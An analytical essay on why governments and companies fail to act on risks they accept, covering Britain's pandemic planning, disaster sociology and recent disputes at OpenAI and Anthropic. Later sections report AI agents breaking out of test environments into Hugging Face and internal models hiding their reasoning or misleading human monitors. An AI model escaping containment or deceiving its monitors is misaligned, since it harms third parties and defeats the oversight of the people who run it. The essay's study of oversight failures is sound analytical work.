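The Act also calls for plans to meet survivors' basic needs and an exercise to test those plans. Both are harder than the assessment. Researchers can describe a volcanic winter from published studies, but FEMA would have to work out who would feed the population after a failed harvest, which stores the food would come from, and who would decide where it went first. A completed assessment is therefore weak evidence that the country is better prepared. Resulting changes to federal plans and stockpiles would be better evidence.

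### Testing the register against Covid-19

Britain had listed a pandemic among its most serious risks for years before Covid-19, and in 2019 an international index ranked the country second in the world for health security. In its first report, published in July 2024, the official inquiry into the pandemic concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

Until 2023 officials based the register's worst case on influenza. They reasoned that any new airborne disease would behave much like influenza, so one plan would cover both. But influenza planners expected the virus to spread too quickly to stop, and concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead. The Inquiry criticised them for giving too little thought to preventing the spread. Officials had no tested plan for a national lockdown and no system ready to trace contacts on a large scale.

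The assessment had separate scenarios for pandemic influenza and new infectious diseases, but the second assumed a small outbreak that health officials would contain. Covid-19 matched neither scenario, since it was a new coronavirus that spread as widely as pandemic influenza. The 2025 edition keeps a version of the new-disease scenario, with up to 2,000 cases.

Before Covid-19, planners had allowed for more than 800,000 deaths, and Covid-19 killed over 200,000 people in Britain, so a higher impact score would not have helped. The planners needed several different kinds of scenario, including some in which the government could stop the disease by acting early. The Inquiry recommended moving away from reliance on a single worst case. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a review of the national method, similarly recommends using several techniques for building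 scenarios to explore what planners do not know.

Exercises had exposed some of the weaknesses. In February 2016 health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice, which raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment. That October, Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic and showed that the country's plans were not sufficient for a severe one. By June 2020, three months after the first lockdown, the government had completed eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations.

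The UK Government has since admitted that it was not as prepared as it should have been. It responded to the Inquiry in January 2025, and its later progress report lists actions including a new resilience academy and revised guidance for the scientists who advise in emergencies. Departments now have to consider diseases that spread by any of five routes: air, blood or sexual contact, touch, food and water, or carriers such as mosquitoes. The government published a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, drawing on the first findings from Exercise Pegasus.

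The main pandemic scenario in the 2025 register still assumes a respiratory disease that makes half the population ill and kills 2.5% of them, the same proportions that influenza planners used in 2011. The register describes other diseases as variations on this scenario. According to the Cabinet Office, officials are reviewing the method to consider multiple scenarios for each risk, and will start applying the lessons in 2027.

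The Inquiry also asked for an independent body, established by law, to scrutinise preparations, and for a report to be published within three months of every exercise. The Cabinet Office has instead promised to convene a series of independent panels itself, and tested the idea in December 2025. It planned to publish the full report on Pegasus in winter 2026, about a year after the main exercise days. Both choices make it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials are acting on the lessons, though neither shows that officials are ignoring them.

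### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organisations facing a disaster they do not know how to manage often produce "fantasy documents", detailed plans whose main effect is to persuade regulators, the public and sometimes the planners themselves that someone is in control. The planners may be sincere. This problem differs from decoupling, because an organisation could follow a fantasy document exactly and still fail.

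Clarke's evidence comes mainly from three American cases. The oil companies operating in Prince William Sound, Alaska, had a plan for recovering a very large spill. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, their equipment arrived hours late, but the plan would have failed even with better discipline, because nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a spill that size in open water. Civil defence officials planned to move millions of city dwellers to the countryside before a nuclear war, and the postal service planned how to keep delivering their mail. On Long Island, an electricity company drew up an evacuation plan for its Shoreham nuclear plant. Local officials refused to take part, so the company proposed using its own employees as emergency workers, but the plant never opened commercially.

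In each case planners treated an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of one they understood. They planned nuclear evacuations much like hurricane evacuations, although people leaving before a hurricane do not fear radiation or expect their destination to be destroyed. British officials did this to a lesser degree when they assumed that a plan for influenza would serve for other respiratory diseases. Their plan was partly wrong but not a fantasy, since they had much better grounds for it in the experience of earlier influenza pandemics.

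Clarke chose cases in which the plans were implausible, so his cases cannot show how common such plans are. Other disaster researchers stress that planning can help even when the plan is wrong, because people from different organisations meet, learn what the others can do and practise making decisions together. For example, the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 destroyed New York City's emergency operations centre. Staff rebuilt it within days at a pier on the Hudson River, where the people, the room and some of the equipment were ready for a biological attack exercise planned for 12 September. The sociologists James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who studied the response, attributed much of the recovery to the relationships and habits that staff had built up beforehand.

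That benefit has limits. The staff in New York could improvise because they were doing familiar work, such as finding supplies and coordinating crews, in a city that mostly still functioned. Good contacts would not have helped Alaskan crews recover oil with equipment incapable of recovering it, and they might not help officials switch off an AI system that had copied itself to computers abroad. A planner can look for such gaps by asking which capability the plan depends on and whether anyone has demonstrated it, even on a small scale.

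An exercise can provide that check if the organisers let participants fail. Exercise Cygnus provided one, but most of its recommendations had still not been fully carried out by the time Covid-19 had killed tens of thousands of people.

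## Why officials and organisations that accept a risk may still not act

The British officials who left most of Exercise Cygnus's recommendations unfinished accepted that a pandemic could happen. Policymakers elsewhere describe the same failure to act on accepted risks. Between late 2019 and the end of 2020, Nathan and Hyams asked 16 policymakers what dangers technology might bring over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them, and what obstacles they faced.

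### What the policymakers described

Nathan and Hyams interviewed people they knew, and others they found through those people, for 30 to 80 minutes each. They grouped the answers under four themes: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

Many people doubted that existing arrangements were adequate. In early 2020, a health-security specialist at the United Nations said that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". A few months earlier, a government adviser had recalled that the United States rethought its approach to terrorism only after 11 September 2001, and feared that the world would likewise prepare for a pandemic only after one had struck.

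Several interviewees moved quickly from a threat to a task they knew how to do, a habit that Nathan and Hyams call the problem-solving mindset. One, who worked on British research policy, had been discussing future technologies in the early days of Covid-19, but the conversation soon turned to the merits of a small research body with little red tape and a direct link to central government. This habit gets useful things done, but people can stop discussing a threat that has no obvious next task, even though nobody has dismissed it.

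Nathan and Hyams grouped remarks about incentives and power under realism. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as an unpredictable exception. An international civil servant said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to their member states, the news cycle and rival agencies. Another interviewee blamed a lack of time and compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". The remedy depends on the obstacle, since a busy lawmaker may welcome a ready-made proposal, but a state that gains from a military or commercial race has a reason to resist one.

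A congressional aide moved money by rewording a directive, without the member of Congress having to accept the risk. But this account comes from the person who claims credit for the change, and it doesn't show that the research made anyone safer.

Interviewees disagreed about whether the phrase "global catastrophic risk" is usable in government. One said that it "scares" senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation", which sounds closer to what officials already do. Another hoped that within three to five years they could use the phrase with a four-star general without looking like "a doomsday prepper". Congress put the phrase into law in 2022, which has given it some respectability.

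Many interviewees placed more hope in scientific codes of conduct, funders, insurers and companies than in governments. None proposed a commissioner for future generations or a similar reform without prompting. Nathan and Hyams suggest studying whether policymakers overlook changes to their own institutions.

The interviews show how some policymakers reason, but not how many others agree with them. Even a random sample of 16 could miss a view held by about one policymaker in six, and this sample was not random. People with links to academic researchers may be unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also took place before chatbots had brought AI to most officials' attention.

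### Scientists who leave governance to others

Officials often rely on scientists to tell them when research is becoming dangerous. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) reports 15 interviews with researchers, about half in AI and half in biotechnology, mostly in the United States. Nathan and Hyams found what they call an engineering mindset, a curiosity about how things work that crowds out interest in rules. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing". Another computer scientist said colleagues know someone will have to build institutions to control advanced AI, but think "it's somebody else's job".

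Many of the researchers presented themselves as exceptions to their field's indifference, yet they often worried more about a neighbouring field than their own. One who had seen safety norms develop in DNA synthesis was amazed to find none in protein design. Nathan and Hyams connect this to David Collingridge's 1980 argument that people can change a technology most easily before they know its effects. The scientists who could steer a technology early tend to ignore its governance, while those who worry about it work in neighbouring fields and have little influence over it. The interviews cannot establish whether other scientists are as indifferent as the interviewees think. Other scientists may care more than their colleagues realise, or the study may have attracted the few who care.

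Researchers also cited money to explain their colleagues' behaviour. Technical work pays better than policy work, and one interviewee described specialists leaving Washington for California. But some scientists had created rules when no government did. A consortium of DNA synthesis companies screens orders for dangerous sequences, although membership is voluntary and its members handle only about 80% of orders. One of its founders had to "stare down" people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who released it.

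Together, the two sets of interviews describe a risk that nobody takes responsibility for. Some policymakers complained that their colleagues defer too much to technical experts, while many technical experts prefer to leave policy to someone else. This explains why nobody takes on a problem, but not why an organisation might still fail to act after it has taken one on, written a policy and appointed staff. Sociologists have proposed several explanations for this second kind of failure.

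### Policies that outsiders expect

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the classic account of decoupling, in which an organisation's formal policies differ from what its staff do. They argued that organisations adopt many policies because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. The policy brings trust and funding, but following it may interfere with the work. Managers therefore keep the policy, let staff carry on as before, and avoid inspections that would expose the difference. Nobody has to lie, because everyone can assume in good faith that colleagues are following the policy.

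Meyer and Rowan's essay was mainly theoretical, but others have since tested the idea. In 2001 James Westphal and Edward Zajac published a study of large American companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares. Investors generally welcomed these announcements, but some of the companies never carried out the plans. This happened more often when top executives had power over the board, and when the company had links to others that had announced buybacks without carrying them out.

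If an organisation followed an expensive rule when no outsider could have detected a breach, that would be evidence against decoupling. An unfinished task is not enough to establish decoupling. For example, the Covid-19 inquiry found that preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning. That looks more like the shortage of time that Nathan and Hyams heard about than a policy adopted for show.

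### Warning signs that become normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew, because rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA went ahead with the launch. NASA's records suggested that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

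Engineers first found damage to a ring after a flight in 1981. They calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and noted that there was a second ring behind it. They recorded the problem as an acceptable risk. When later flights returned with more damage, they repeated the analysis and again concluded that the joint was safe. Engineers came to expect damage that had once been a departure from the design. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

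The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. The engineers had focused on flights with damaged O-rings, and among those flights damage showed no clear link with temperature. A presidential commission later included the undamaged flights and concluded that damage was almost certain below 65 degrees Fahrenheit. The engineers had access to this evidence but did not present it in a persuasive form. Managers also in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe, which was an unusual demand.

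The pattern recurred in 2003, when foam from the fuel tank damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* and another crew died. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. The official investigators drew on Vaughan's work to explain why.

Vaughan's explanation would be weaker if records showed that managers thought a launch was too dangerous and approved it anyway. Some critics read the *Challenger* evidence this way and emphasise schedule pressure more. Hindsight also makes the explanation hard to test, because complex projects produce many small anomalies, and a researcher who starts from a disaster can nearly always find tolerated warnings before it. A fair test would also examine anomalies that engineers accepted and that did not lead to an accident.

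### Risk management as protection from blame

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argues in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations increasingly manage the risk to their own reputations alongside the risk to the public. An official who expects an inquiry after any disaster has reason to keep records, consult widely and avoid firm judgements that might prove wrong. Those records are evidence that the official followed the correct procedure, but not necessarily that anyone reduced the danger. One of Clarke's fantasy documents could protect an official in the same way.

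Power later applied the argument to banks, whose elaborate risk systems did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. He mainly interprets regulations, professional guidance and corporate practice, so he offers less evidence about any single decision than Vaughan does about *Challenger*.

An organisation that voluntarily exposed itself to blame would count against Power's explanation. For example, a manager who stops a valuable project on uncertain evidence will be blamed for the cost and can seldom prove that stopping it prevented a disaster. But fear of blame can also lead to action, because doing nothing may be harder to defend after a public warning. The explanation can therefore fit almost any outcome unless an analyst says beforehand which choice would be easier to defend.

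### Ignored warnings and three dismissals at OpenAI

All three explanations can be applied to OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to a *New York Times* report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the company also missed or failed to act on several signs in the weeks before the break-in that its models were escaping their test environments.

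The reported facts do not establish that this was normalisation of deviance. The engineers Vaughan studied saw the damage, analysed it and decided that it was acceptable. A sign that nobody noticed cannot have become normal through that process. In their reported reply, the executives also talked about the schedule rather than arguing on technical grounds that the tests were safe, which looks more like the knowing trade-off Vaughan had expected to find at NASA. Records of how staff classified earlier, smaller escapes would be better evidence.

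OpenAI's partial pause in August counts against the idea that its safety policy was only for show, since the company delayed valuable work under a written rule. Power's explanation is harder to judge. OpenAI's published technical account of the break-in included signals the company had missed, which a company concerned only with avoiding blame might have left out. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that members of Congress complained that the company's 31 August reply to them did not mention the two employees' warnings.

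On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says that an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers. It did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR.

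The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says the company was still developing its policies for the investigation as the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they then stood. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

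Members of Congress cite another report that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The disappearing messages do not settle the question, because they would be useful both for leaking secrets and for keeping ordinary conversations private.

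Without the details of the alleged violations, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right. Investigators could compare the three with employees who handled similar information in similar ways but were not involved in safety disputes. OpenAI's account would be more convincing if it had dismissed those employees too, and the researchers' account would be more convincing if it had only warned them.

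The effect on other staff does not depend entirely on OpenAI's motive. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal one month can lead to dismissal the next, employees have to guess what is allowed. A cautious employee may then avoid outside evaluators altogether, even if the company had a sound reason for dismissing all three people. They also point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. It would be some evidence against decoupling if evaluators receive that access, but decoupling would be a fair description if their access shrinks while the promise stands.

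### Staff doubts about unreleased models

The most direct recent evidence that people can accept a risk while working for an organisation that keeps creating it was published on 24 November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with debates about this described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

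The report draws on two dozen sources, too few to show how many of the thousands of staff hold each view. It does show that some senior leaders share the worry. Anthropic's head of alignment research had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman had publicly praised a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

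The companies can reply that they are acting. They have not released the models that worry their staff, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow future releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", said that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security. That delay is evidence against decoupling, provided the company would have done the same without publicity. Some employees still told Mills that they feared executives would put profits first.

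Economic competition could explain why a company might share its employees' fears and keep training, even without the three sociological explanations. Each company may expect its rivals to continue if it stops. Nathan and Hyams's policymakers described this competition, and it would persist in a company with an honest policy, alert engineers and no fear of blame. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Axios noted in August that all the leading companies had signed a letter of that name and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. If rivals accepted a limit that everyone could verify and a company still refused to slow down, competition would no longer be a good excuse.

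Companies also compete for staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would leave if it did not pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including the head of safety systems. Employees have some power over their managers because they can leave, but each departure removes someone who might have objected to the next decision.

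### Would clearer language help?

Many communicators recommend describing AI risk in more concrete terms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this advice on 1,063 members of the American public. They wrote 18 messages on six themes, then repeatedly showed each person four messages and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of the six themes.

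The method measures which message people prefer, not whether they later write to a politician. It can show that people found other messages more compelling than those about extinction, but not that the extinction messages have no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues work in campaigning and communications, and they argue openly for the strategy their results support. In practice, a campaign about jobs may produce a law about jobs, and retraining workers would do nothing to keep a model under control.

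Their results challenge Nathan and Hyams's suggestion that the language of global catastrophe might deter officials but help to raise public awareness. At least on AI, the public seems to like this language no more than officials do. Like the policymakers, many members of the public also accept the risk but focus on other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet people rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment when asked about important problems.

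Experiments on officials are much rarer. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy, varying whether the message told a story or gave expert information. The legislators engaged with both about equally, so a story may open a conversation as well as a technical briefing does. But clicking on a link is weak evidence that a legislator would vote for a law. None of this evidence suggests that better wording would have changed the outcome at OpenAI, where the two employees named a specific fault and executives reportedly answered with a deadline.

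### Pressure, outside review and protected dissent

Politicians can make it harder to ignore a warning. On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent OpenAI a letter with 11 sets of questions. They asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and they wanted the company to maintain a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed. Such a letter cannot compel a private company to do any of this. If Power is right, more pressure may produce little more than careful record-keeping unless the politicians ask for a result that someone can check.

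Monitoring during tests is one such result. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of it. Engineers may have designed the monitors with that incident in mind, so the replay is an easy test. Even so, it suggests the two employees had asked for something useful and technically possible.

Outside reviewers are the most natural remedy for decoupling, because in Meyer and Rowan's theory decoupling depends on nobody looking closely. They can also help with normalisation, since a newcomer has not spent years getting used to the same damage. But reviewers need to be independent of the people they review. After *Challenger*, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters, yet the *Columbia* investigators found that safety staff still depended for money on the programmes they oversaw. An AI evaluator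 invited in by a company has a similar weakness, because the company can send it away. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify limiting METR's access.

Protecting dissenters makes them less afraid to speak up, but fear was not the only problem in either of the main cases. Thiokol's engineers objected to the launch openly, and OpenAI's employees wrote directly to top executives. Both times, the people in charge heard the warning and could overrule it. A protected channel would have done more if someone without responsibility for the schedule had been required to investigate the warning, reply in writing and, if necessary, stop the work.

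California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients, so an employee who tells one of them too much may have to rely on the company's own rules for protection.

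Outside review and protected dissent work best together, because an evaluator with secure access can check whether a worried employee is right, and the employee can tell the evaluator where to look. Neither can remove competitive pressure. That would require governments willing to set a limit that applies to every competitor.
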